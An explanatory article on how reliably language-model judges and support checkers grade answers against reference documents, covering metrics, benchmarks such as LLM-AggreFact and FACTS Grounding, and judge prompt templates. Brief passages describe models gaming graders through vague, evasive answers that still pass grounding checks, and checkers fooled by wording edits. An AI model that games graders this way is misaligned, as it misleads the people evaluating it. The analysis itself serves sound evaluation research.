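# Reliability of automated grading of model outputs against reference documents

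## What it means to grade an answer against a reference

Automated grading against a reference uses software to decide whether a language model's answer agrees with a reference text. The reference may be a document the model had to work from, a stored answer, or web pages that the grader looks up. Developers and researchers grade this way because a test of a new model can involve thousands of answers, and human graders are slow and expensive. The grader is now usually a second language model. Both the grader and the people who wrote the reference make mistakes, so a score is harder to interpret than it looks.

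In an invented example, a visitor asks a chatbot when the Harlow Street Bridge opened. Working from a tourist leaflet, the chatbot replies: "The Harlow Street Bridge crosses the River Wend. It opened in 1931. Edith Marsh designed it, and it is the longest bridge in the county." The bridge opened in 1932, but the leaflet has 1931 because of a misprint. Marsh did design the bridge, though her name isn't in the leaflet. It is not the longest bridge in the county, and the leaflet has no information about that.

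The reply contains four claims, which are statements that a grader can check separately. A grader that compares them with the leaflet passes the river and the date and fails the other two. A grader that uses a gold answer looks only for the date. The gold answer is the one that a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) treats as correct. If it is "1932", the reply fails. If the benchmark's author copied the date from the leaflet, the gold answer is "1931" and the same reply passes. A grader that searches the web might find a newspaper report of the opening with the right year and Marsh's name, or on another day a travel blog whose author copied the leaflet.

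| Claim | Leaflet | Gold answer "1932" | Newspaper found by search | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the River Wend | Supported | Not checked | Supported | Yes |
| Opened in 1931 | Supported | Wrong | Contradicted | No |
| Edith Marsh designed it | Not mentioned | Not checked | Supported | Yes |
| Longest in the county | Not mentioned | Not checked | Not mentioned | No |

A claim is supported, or grounded, if the reference contains or implies it. It is true if it is correct about the world, regardless of the reference. With the leaflet as the reference, the reply contains all four combinations. The claim about the river is supported and true, the one about Marsh is unsupported but true, and the one about length is unsupported and false. The date is supported but false because the leaflet is wrong, so a chatbot that makes only claims the leaflet supports can get a perfect score for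 support while giving visitors the wrong year.

True claims without support are common in human writing. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. A model's summary of one article, about the London mayoral election, correctly added the year, 2016, which the article did not give. Of the summaries written by the BBC's own journalists, 76.9% contained something that the article did not support, and the researchers presumed, without checking, that these additions were true. Over 90% of the models' additions were false. Lack of support was therefore a much better sign of error in the 2020 models' summaries than in the journalists'.

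Among newer models, too, one that is better at keeping to a supplied document can be worse at answering factual questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the two skills separately. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% for keeping to a supplied document, ahead of its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, with 69.0%. On short factual questions that the models had to answer from parametric knowledge (what a model knows from training, without looking anything up), Gemini 3 Pro led by 76.4% to 63.2%. Three people had checked each gold answer to those questions on the web, and the answer also had to appear in Wikipedia. Agreement with such an answer is decent evidence of truth, though strictly it is agreement with what the checkers could find online. For questions about pictures, the same researchers used a longer kind of gold answer, a list of facts that a good reply must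 include.

### What counts as support

A document can imply things it doesn't state word for word, so support needs a sharper definition. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, provides one that much later work uses, called "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS. Let s be a statement that a reader can understand on its own, given the time t at which it is made. Let P be the passages from some larger collection that the system offers as its source. Then s is attributable to P if a generic hearer, interpreting s at time t, would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

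Their worked example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source paragraph gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release, November 1968. It doesn't give his age, but a hearer can work it out from the dates, so the statement counts as supported. "He was 25 years old" can't be graded until somebody fills in from the conversation who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to. The time t at which a statement is made matters for one such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which the same paragraph supports in 2021 but would not have supported in 2010.

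It is less clear how much background knowledge the hearer may use. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Careful people can disagree about whether the source supports the claim, so some disagreement between a grader and the people who check it comes from the definition of support and would remain even if everyone paid perfect attention.

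AIS deliberately does not measure whether an answer is true, because its inventors wanted to measure the quality of the source separately. *TRUE* (2022), which compares automatic methods for finding unsupported text, also checks text only against the source, regardless of real-world facts.

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, define automated grading as a function that takes a document and a claim and returns 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. An answer with many claims also needs a rule for combining their scores. Claim-level scoring gives the bridge reply two out of four against the leaflet. Response-level scoring fails the whole reply if any claim fails, so the bridge reply scores 0.

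### From matching words to asking a model

The older graders compared strings of characters. Exact match passes an answer only if it equals one of the gold answers, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Longer texts were graded with ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words and short runs of words a summary shares with a reference (*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, 2020). Matching takes little computation and seldom passes a wrong short answer, but it fails a great many right ones. In an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the gold answer was "8 September 2010" and the model wrote a full sentence, as chatbots do, ending in "September 8, 2010". When Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, put 301 questions to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model,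 exact match passed 12.6% of its answers and human readers passed 71.4%. Counting shared words can also give a wrong text a high score. *TRUE* includes a pair of sentences with nearly identical words, but one has Tommy Lee producing some tracks and Michael Beinhorn on drums, and the other swaps their roles.

Entailment models partly solved this problem. They estimate whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. With the document as premise and the answer as hypothesis, this comes close to testing whether the document supports the answer. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores had a correlation of 0.43 with people's judgments of support, compared with 0.20 for the best ROUGE score. In *TRUE*, an entailment model ranked a supported text above an unsupported one 81.5% of the time, averaged over nine datasets, compared with 63.8%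 for word overlap and 50% by chance. The model was less accurate on documents longer than about 200 words, and it could miss a small error in an otherwise faithful text.

Researchers then began asking a general language model, called a judge in this role, whether an answer was correct. Kamalloo and colleagues' prompt contained little more than the question, the gold answer, the candidate answer and "Is candidate correct?" The results were mixed. Human readers had rejected 47 InstructGPT answers that contained unfounded material. As a judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of them, and GPT-4 accepted 9. A year later the judges were better. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo answer 400 trivia questions. People marked 91.5% of its answers correct, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, as judge, marked 92.25% correct, and exact match marked 58.25% correct.

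Judges are much more reliable when they have the gold answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had the model DeepSeek v3 grade answers to mathematics problems with and without it. Agreement with the correct verdicts was 0.98 with the gold answer and 0.72 without, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On harder questions in natural language, over 80% of the errors that strong judges made without a gold answer were wrong answers marked as correct. With one, even small recent models agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. That result covers questions with a single right answer, and nobody in the study tried to fool the grader. The human graders also mostly lacked the expertise to do more than compare each reply with the gold answer. Human-level agreement here therefore means that models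 and people applied the gold answer in the same way, and agreement would be just as high if that answer were wrong.

### Counting a grader's mistakes

A grader's mistakes affect the scores of the models under test, so researchers measure the grader by having people label a sample of answers as good or bad and counting how often it disagrees with them. "Good" means whatever the grader is supposed to detect, such as "supported" or "matches the gold answer". The human labels can also be wrong. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, two annotators disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers. *TRUE* rechecked 80 cases that the three best methods all seemed to get wrong and found that the human label was wrong in 35 of them.

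Suppose people have labelled 100 answers, 90 good and 10 bad, and two graders then mark them. Grader A accepts every answer, while Grader B reads each one before marking it.

| | 90 good answers | 10 bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A | accepts 90, rejects 0 | accepts 10, rejects 0 |
| Grader B | accepts 81, rejects 9 | accepts 2, rejects 8 |

All the usual measures come from these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Grader A | Grader B |
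|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | right decisions out of all decisions | 90% | 89% |
| False pass rate | share of bad answers accepted | 100% | 20% |
| False fail rate | share of good answers rejected | 0% | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the share of good answers accepted and the share of bad answers rejected | 50% | 85% |
| Macro-F1 | average of the F1 scores for "good" and "bad" | 0.47 | 0.76 |
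| Cohen's kappa | agreement after subtracting chance | 0 | 0.53 |

The F1 score for a class is 2c / (2c + w + m), where c is the number of answers the grader correctly put in the class, w is the number it incorrectly put there, and m is the number it missed. For grader B, the F1 score is 162 / (162 + 2 + 9), or 0.94, for the class "good" and 16 / (16 + 9 + 2), or 0.59, for "bad". Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

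Kappa is (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. Grader B accepts 83% of the answers and the human labels accept 90%, so two raters accepting at random at those rates would agree on 0.83 × 0.90 + 0.17 × 0.10, or 76.4% of cases. The observed agreement of 89% is about halfway between 76.4% and perfect agreement, so grader B's kappa is about 0.5. Grader A's kappa is zero because its observed agreement is 90%, the same as expected by chance.

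The grader that never reads anything has the highest plain accuracy. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from tests to choose judges for long answers about a document. One candidate was OpenAI's GPT-4o with a prompt template named after SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. It was 83.7% accurate but accepted 98.4% of the bad answers, and its macro-F1 was 47.0 out of 100, about the same as grader A's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a different prompt was less accurate, at 77.8%, but accepted only 21% of the bad answers.

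Macro-F1 and kappa detect the problem with grader A, but they also depend on the mix of answers. If grader B graded 50 good and 50 bad answers with the same two error rates, its macro-F1 would rise from 0.76 to 0.85 and its kappa from 0.53 to 0.70, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 85%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for this reason in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025). Kappa can also be very low despite high agreement when almost everything is good. In *ragR* (2026), a study of software for grading answers built on retrieved documents, two annotators disagreed on only one of 30 statements but had a kappa of 0 because one of them had accepted all 30.

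Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a grader makes. On one dataset of expert questions, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-7B, a support checker (a model that decides whether a document supports a claim), had the same balanced accuracy with the two figures nearly swapped. Someone screening medical summaries would probably choose a different grader from someone filtering training data, so the two error rates belong next to the average.

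Finally, papers differ in which class they call "positive". Jacovi and colleagues call an answer positive when the document supports it, and Cheng and colleagues, in their test with pictures, call it positive when it contains no contradiction. In *TRUE* the positive class is unsupported text, and in the examples of Collot and colleagues it is responses that break a rule. A "false positive rate" is therefore the false pass rate in the first two works and the false fail rate in the other two. The choice affects precision, the share of answers labeled positive that really are positive, even more. Grader B's precision is 98% if good answers are positive (81 out of 83) and 47% if bad ones are (8 out of 17). Its balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and kappa are the same either way.

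## Checkers that decide whether a document supports a claim

A support checker takes a document and a claim and returns a score for how well the document supports the claim. Grading software runs it on every sentence of a long answer. A chatbot's biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 separate facts, so checking each one against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives this count as a reason to train small, cheap models for the job instead of sending every check to a large one.

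Tang and colleagues' models, which share the paper's name, give each claim a score between 0 and 1, and a claim that scores above 0.5 counts as supported. The software's demonstration uses a one-sentence document about students who gather in the school library to study for their final exams. The claim that the students are preparing for an examination scores 0.98, and the claim that they are on vacation scores 0.007. Most checkers' scores are similarly close to 0 or 1, so a small change in the threshold alters few verdicts.

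A low score doesn't show what is wrong with a claim. The checker gives the same verdict, "unsupported", whether the document contradicts the claim or never mentions it. It is also meant to give this verdict to a sentence with three supported facts and one unsupported fact.

Small models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software cuts a long document into chunks, always at the end of a sentence, and scores the claim against each chunk separately. For the version built on Google's Flan-T5 model, a chunk is about 500 words. If d₁ to d_K are the chunks, and M(d, c) is the score of claim c against text d, the final score is the highest one:

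score(c) = max { M(d₁, c), …, M(d_K, c) }

Suppose a checker splits a 1,400-word guide to the Harlow Street Bridge into three chunks, and the claim that the bridge opened in 1931 scores 0.03, 0.91 and 0.10 against them. The checker uses the highest score, 0.91, and the claim passes. Averaging the scores would have failed it, because most of a long document has nothing to do with any particular claim. But using the highest score requires all the evidence for a claim to be in the same chunk.

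Even a short passage can be hard to check. Tang and colleagues give the example of a broadcast transcript in which one speaker expects airlines to say that weather and labor problems are out of their control. Another replies, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together". A model summarized this as some airlines arguing that both factors are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The transcript supports three of the four facts in that sentence. It doesn't support the claim that experts disagree about the weather, because the second speaker accepts that excuse. To catch the error, a checker has to split the sentence into separate facts and combine the two speakers' remarks.

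Existing training data had few cases like this, so Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to make them. One of their claims is that the Tijuana Stadium has a capacity of 3,000. GPT-4 wrote a passage that supports the claim by giving the old capacity, 1,500, in one sentence and mentioning in another that renovations doubled it. It then wrote a similar passage that leaves out the renovations and so doesn't support the claim. Another method started from real news articles. GPT-4 summarized part of an article in a sentence, the software deleted the article's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 judged which facts in the summary still had support.

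The two methods produced 14,000 examples. Three of the researchers checked 80 of them and found that about four in five labels were right, slightly fewer than a single human annotator got right. Despite these errors, training on the examples improved accuracy. The best of the 2024 models had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% on ten test datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, and its average fell to 59.9% when the researchers left their own examples out of the training. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost 24 cents with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

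The same experiments cast doubt on the common practice of splitting each sentence into separate facts before checking it. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered that of the best MiniCheck model by 1.4 points, and multiplied the cost by two to four. It can still help a person see which part of a sentence failed the check.

### LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact, a collection that researchers use to rank checkers, consists of the ten test datasets and an eleventh, RAGTruth, that the team added in August 2024. Each item has a document, a claim and a human label, "supported" or "unsupported". The claims are usually whole sentences, and most come from language models that were summarizing news, interviews or council meetings, or answering questions using search. One dataset, WiCE, pairs Wikipedia sentences with the web pages they cite.

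In the original ten datasets, the average document length ranges from about 100 words in some to over 1,800 in another, and the share of unsupported claims in the test sets ranges from 10% to 77%. Tang and colleagues excluded datasets with deliberately planted errors, which may not resemble the errors models make. They also excluded the labelled biographies from FActScore, a method for checking biographies against Wikipedia. The labellers could have consulted articles other than those given to a checker, so some labels would be wrong about whether the supplied document supports the claim.

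LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks models by balanced accuracy averaged over its datasets, using the same threshold for all of them. In the 2024 results, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger MiniCheck model from Bespoke Labs, ranked first, ahead of general models many times its size, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A narrow lead in such a ranking means little, partly because the labels contain mistakes. *Verifying the Verifiers*, a study of 13 models on examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, found that about 16% of the data was ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and that this substantially affected which models ranked highest.

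### What equal scores can hide

Godbole and Jia examined five checkers from the leaderboard in detail: two OpenAI models used as judges (GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo), Bespoke-7B, and two small MiniCheck models, one built on Flan-T5 and the other on RoBERTa, an older language model. Bespoke-7B had the highest average balanced accuracy at 77.4%, followed by GPT-4 Turbo at 76.2%. When Godbole and Jia split RAGTruth into its four parts, making 14 datasets in total, GPT-4 Turbo moved ahead with 76.9% to Bespoke-7B's 76.7%, so the two were practically tied.

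They often rejected different claims, though. Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both checkers rejected by the number that at least one rejected. The result was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. This measure is strict, since two checkers that each reject 100 claims and agree on 66 of them have an overlap of only 49% (66 out of 134). Still, a developer who reads the rejected claims to learn what a chatbot gets wrong would see a quite different list with the other checker. The overlap was lower on datasets where under a quarter of the claims were unsupported. On those datasets, even a low false fail rate produces many wrong rejections, and the two checkers may not make the same ones.

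The checkers' error rates also varied from one kind of text to another. The table gives both rates for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | GPT-4 Turbo: false pass | GPT-4 Turbo: false fail | Bespoke-7B: false pass | Bespoke-7B: false fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 71% | 2% | 70% | 6% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum (interview summaries) | 59% | 4% | 48% | 8% |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 47% | 32% | 33% | 47% |
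| WiCE (Wikipedia sentences) | 26% | 15% | 14% | 16% |
| FactCheck-GPT (facts from ChatGPT's answers) | 15% | 26% | 9% | 35% |
| Average of all 14 | 34% | 12% | 31% | 16% |

On average, the two best checkers accepted about a third of the unsupported claims. They were most lenient with news summaries, where they accepted about 70% of unsupported claims. On ExpertQA, each checker's rate of accepting unsupported claims was close to the other's rate of rejecting supported ones, so their balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 61% and 60%. No checker in the study scored above 61% on ExpertQA, and the labels may be partly responsible. Godbole and Jia point to earlier work in which the human labellers had seen information that the checkers had not.

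Most people who use a checker want to know how often a model makes unsupported claims, but a checker's balanced accuracy is a poor guide to how well it estimates that rate. In TofuEval-MediaSum, which has summaries by six models, human annotators labeled 19.2% of one model's sentences as unsupported, and 49.0% of its summaries had at least one such sentence. The five checkers gave very different figures for the same summaries.

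| Grader | Balanced accuracy on the dataset | Sentences rejected | Summaries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.5% | 6.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.3% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Bespoke-7B | 72.1% | 15.7% | 40.4% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 68.4% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 68.8% | 31.4% | 78.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo underestimates the share of unsupported sentences by 12.9 points and the share of unsupported summaries by 29.8 points. The RoBERTa model has almost the same balanced accuracy but overestimates the share of unsupported summaries by 29.8 points. The estimates differ because the models make different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 59% of the unsupported sentences and rejected only 4% of the supported ones, so it missed far more errors than it wrongly reported. The RoBERTa model accepted 37% of the unsupported sentences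 and rejected 25% of the supported ones. Because about four in five sentences in this dataset were supported, it wrongly reported more errors than it missed. The gaps are wider for summaries because one wrong verdict on a sentence can be enough to change the verdict on the whole summary.

The same checker can err in the opposite direction on another dataset. One system in ExpertQA, built on GPT-4, made unsupported claims 22% of the time according to the human labels. The estimate was 53% with GPT-4 Turbo as the checker and 75% with Bespoke-7B. A checker's record on interviews therefore doesn't show whether it will underestimate or overestimate the rate of unsupported claims in a model's answers to experts' questions. Godbole and Jia could bring the estimates closer to the human figures by using a small labelled sample to set the threshold.

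The checkers were more reliable at comparing models. For each pair of models, Godbole and Jia tested whether error rates differed significantly according to the human labels and according to the checker's verdicts. They counted the checker as wrong if the two results disagreed on whether the difference was significant. On eight datasets, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong on an average of about 26% of pairs and Bespoke-7B on about 20% (closer to 23% according to the paper's own tables). Neither checker ranked the significantly worse model higher in any of these cases, though the RoBERTa model did so once.

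Many of these mistakes involved models with similar error rates. Bespoke-7B ranked every pair correctly on LFQA, a dataset of long answers where the models' true error rates range from 7% to 79%. In the part of RAGTruth with answers to search questions, the rates range only from 0.6% to 8.4%, and both leading checkers got half the pairs wrong. Leading models today are often this close to each other, so the RAGTruth result is probably the better guide to how far a checker can be trusted to rank them.

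### Paraphrases and distant passages

Godbole and Jia also found two patterns in the mistakes, the first of which concerns wording. For each claim, they calculated the share of its pairs of neighboring words that also appear in the document. All five checkers tended to accept unsupported claims that shared many pairs with the document and to reject supported claims that shared few. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught unsupported claims with high overlap only about half the time.

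Suppose a guide to the Harlow Street Bridge contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931 after the council had rejected two earlier designs." One chatbot writes that the bridge opened in 1931 after the council had approved two earlier designs. Ten of the claim's twelve word pairs appear in the guide, but the one changed word makes the claim contradict it. Another chatbot writes, "Councillors turned down a pair of proposals before the crossing was built." The guide supports this claim, though it shares no word pairs with the guide's sentence. A checker biased toward shared wording is more likely to pass the first claim and fail the second.

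The pattern alone doesn't prove that wording is the cause, since a heavily reworded claim may also take more inference to verify. Godbole and Jia cite separate work by Ramprasad and Wallace, which found that people could manipulate such checkers' scores with edits that didn't change a claim's meaning. That makes wording a likelier explanation. The bias favors models that copy, so a model that puts a document into its own words, as a good summarizer should, may get a worse score.

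The second bias comes from chunking. The claim about the Tijuana Stadium depends on two facts, the old capacity and the renovation. If a long article gives them a thousand words apart, they fall in different chunks. Neither chunk alone supports a capacity of 3,000, so the highest score is low and the checker rejects the claim, even though the article supports it.

To measure the effect of chunking, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-7B twice on documents of more than 500 words, once with the full text and once in 500-word chunks. On average, chunking reduced the share of claims that the checker accepted by 6 points. The largest change was on WiCE, where the share of supported claims it accepted fell from 84% to 63%, while the share of unsupported claims it rejected rose from 87% to 91%. Verdicts changed mostly when no single chunk contained as many of the claim's word pairs as the whole document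 did. In those cases, more than 10% of verdicts switched to "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets, and under 5% switched the other way. One advantage of a large judge is that it can read the entire document at once, which avoids this problem.

### Vectara's leaderboard and FaithJudge

All of these checkers date from 2024. The company Vectara runs a well-known public leaderboard that relies on an even smaller checker, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). Since 2023, Vectara has asked language models to summarize a fixed set of short articles, with a median length of about 217 words, using only what each article contains. HHEM then decides which summaries contain unsupported material. By 2025 the leaderboard covered more than 130 models.

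HHEM's own developers found that it was not accurate enough. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested it alongside other checkers on four human-labelled datasets. When HHEM graded whole summaries, its balanced accuracy was 77% on summaries by older models, 69% on summaries of council meetings, 64% on RAGTruth summaries and 53% on FaithBench, which is little better than chance.

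FaithBench consists of 75 articles from Vectara's leaderboard, each with summaries by ten models, in which people marked the unsupported passages. FaithBench deliberately uses articles on which automatic checkers disagreed. HHEM was one of those checkers, so the 53% understates how well it does on ordinary articles. But general models also had trouble with FaithBench, where the best result without special help was 68.8%, from OpenAI's o3-mini. GPT-4o had the best average over all four datasets, at 77.4%. The datasets differ from LLM-AggreFact's, but this result gives no sign that the judges of early 2025 were much better than the 2024 checkers.

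Tamber and colleagues responded with FaithJudge. Before a judge grades a summary, FaithJudge gives it other models' summaries of the same article, in which people have marked the unsupported passages. With nine such examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. It still accepted 74 of the 396 summaries with clear errors, a false pass rate of 19%, and rejected 27 of the 203 clean ones, or 13%.

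These figures leave out 151 summaries that are harder to classify. Annotators were unsure about 67 of them, and the other 84 contained what FaithBench calls "benign" additions, which are absent from the article but consistent with general knowledge. The claim that Edith Marsh designed the Harlow Street Bridge would be a benign addition if the leaflet were the source. FaithJudge accepted 50 of the 84 and rejected 34, so it penalizes models inconsistently for additions that are unsupported but true.

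FaithJudge also ranked the models more accurately than the HHEM leaderboard. When Tamber and colleagues counted every kind of unsupported material that people had marked, FaithJudge put 6 of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, and the HHEM leaderboard put 16. But FaithJudge needs people to label several summaries of every article first, which is feasible for a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles but not for checking a chatbot's answers about documents that nobody has labelled. Much of the benefit of these labels may come from showing the judge where other models misread the same article, so o3-mini's 84% is weak evidence of how well it would check summaries of a new article.

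### Locating errors and grading against short evidence

A verdict on a whole summary can be right for the wrong reason. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, therefore asked four large models to describe each error in a summary. In one example, the source gives the ages of the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin as 38 and 39, and dates their Moon landing to four days after a July 16 launch. The summary gives both ages as 39 and the landing date as July 16. The model has to report both errors and no others. The best model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.67 on the benchmark's 1,405 summaries.

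Two kinds of mistake accounted for much of the error. The models reported details missing from a summary as errors, despite instructions to check only what the summary contained. They also passed true statements that were absent from the source, because these matched what the models had learned in training. In the second case, the judge is grading whether a claim is true instead of whether the document supports it. A model whose training data named the bridge's designer might pass the claim about Marsh when given only the leaflet.

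The researchers also found more wrong labels in an existing dataset. They had a language model suggest errors that the dataset's annotators might have missed, then reviewed the suggestions themselves. Of 500 summaries labelled free of errors, 128 contained at least one. A checker that correctly rejected those summaries would have been marked wrong, so some of the errors that studies attribute to checkers are probably errors in the labels.

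Evidence on newer judges comes from a different kind of task. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) tests how well models answer questions about PDF documents that average 51 pages. A model has to give the relevant pages, mark the regions that contain the evidence, state the facts it found there, and answer the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judges whether the marked regions cover the right evidence. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus judges whether the stated facts are consistent with the evidence and, separately, whether the final answer matches the gold answer. Feng and colleagues compared all three judges with human annotators. The region judge agreed with the annotators significantly better than geometric formulas did. The answer judge's AUROC was 0.135 to 0.150 higher than that of the scoring method from an earlier benchmark, MMLongBench-Doc. AUROC measures how well scores separate right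 answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Neither result can be compared directly with the balanced accuracy of the 2024 checkers, and the judges' task is probably easier. Human annotators have already found the right pages, marked the regions and written out the facts, so the judges don't have to find and combine evidence in a 51-page document. Chunking caused errors at that step, and Godbole and Jia's checkers had to do it without help. The facts average about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) each and the gold answers about five, and the judges grade regions and facts only on pages that the model under test identified correctly. This is closer to matching an answer with a gold answer, which even the models of 2025 did nearly as well as people in the study by Chandak and colleagues.

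DocScope's results therefore don't overturn the 2025 findings. GPT-5.5 is far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo and probably also does better on LLM-AggreFact. Finding out how much better, and whether it still favors copied wording, would require testing it on the same claims, preferably after someone has corrected the labels. Developers building a benchmark now could pay people to find the evidence once, which DocScope suggests would make the judge's task much easier.

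## FACTS Grounding: three model judges scoring long answers

In FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, each of the 1,719 prompts contains a whole document, and the judges themselves have to find the evidence in it for every claim in a long answer. The documents average 2,500 tokens, and the longest have up to 32,000, or roughly 20,000 words according to Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Grounding* (2024). Jacovi and colleagues used general language models as judges because they thought specialized checkers either read too little text at once or couldn't do the reasoning that this kind of grading needs.

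Outside annotators took the documents from the web and wrote a request for each one, such as to summarize it, make a comparison or find a particular fact. One prompt pairs a document about federal marijuana prosecutions with the question "What did the first circuit conclude?" Every prompt includes an instruction to use only the document. The researchers removed requests that require creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so the benchmark mostly tests whether a model keeps to its source. They published 860 of the prompts and kept the other 859 private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test.

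An answer passes only if every claim in it is supported by the prompt or needs no support, as with a greeting or an opinion. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each grade every answer. A model's score from each judge is the percentage of its answers that the judge passes, and the benchmark reports the average of the three scores. Google DeepMind calls this average a "factuality score", although the judges check only whether claims are supported, not whether they are true.

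### Why a vague answer has to fail

A model could score well on grounding by saying very little. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind power, based on a research report on renewable energy. The model replies that wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, "but it has some challenges too". The report supports all of that, but the user learns nothing about costs, suitable locations or harm to wildlife.

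The judges first check whether an answer addresses the request. Each judge gets the request, the answer and a second answer for comparison. It lists what the user asked for, compares the answer with the list, and reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. If all three judges report major issues, the answer fails, however well grounded it is.

The eligibility check misses most ineligible answers. Jacovi and colleagues tested it on 450 answers that people had labelled, a third of them ineligible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 63% of the ineligible answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro 74% and GPT-4o 81%. (These figures assume that "positive" means ineligible in this test. If it meant eligible, GPT-4o would have accepted only 45 of the 450 answers, which is hard to believe.) Showing the judges the document as well as the request made them accept more answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro then missed 92% of the ineligible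 ones.

Requiring all three judges to agree weakens the check further, because it can't catch more bad answers than the most lenient judge does. On the test set, that judge is GPT-4o, which caught 19% of them. Jacovi and colleagues wanted to remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on grounding, and the rule would wrongly reject at most 5% of good answers. On the first leaderboard, the check lowered models' scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. A model that is only slightly evasive probably still gains from its evasiveness.

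### How much the judge's prompt matters

Jacovi and colleagues chose a prompt for the grounding check by testing seven templates with each judge on about 400 answers that people had labelled as grounded or not. Each pair of figures in the table gives the false pass rate, then the false fail rate. Bold marks the template they chose for each judge.

| Template | What the judge does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
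|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level | Reasons, then gives one verdict on the whole answer | 73% / 7% | 95% / 4% | 94% / 1% |
| Implicit span-level | Labels each sentence, then gives a verdict, all in one reply | **45% / 11%** | 87% / 1% | 87% / 3% |
| Span-level | Grades each part of the answer in a separate query | 21% / 22% | 79% / 10% | 65% / 10% |
| JSON | Labels each sentence and quotes the evidence, with strict instructions | 34% / 35% | **56% / 5%** | **32% / 17%** |
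| JSON (alt) | The same, without the strict instructions | 47% / 31% | 69% / 4% | 53% / 12% |
| JSON with double-check | Also checks whether each quotation supports its sentence | 26% / 49% | 37% / 21% | 18% / 39% |
| SimpleQA | Uses a template named after a benchmark of short questions | 89% / 1% | 94% / 1% | 98% / 1% |

Even with the chosen templates, the judges accepted between a third and just over half of the ungrounded answers. When they gave a single verdict on the whole answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 73% of the ungrounded answers and the other two accepted nearly all of them. Checking the answer sentence by sentence helped some judges more than others. With the template that worked best for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the researchers' measure, GPT-4o accepted 87% of ungrounded answers.

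The two JSON templates (JSON is a format for structured data) are the most useful pair to compare because they are similar. The strict one requires the judge to treat a sentence as unsupported unless the document contains straightforward, indisputable evidence for it, and forbids outside knowledge unless it is trivial. These instructions and one extra example reduced the false pass rate by 13 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and by 21 points for GPT-4o, while raising the false fail rates by only 1 to 6 points.

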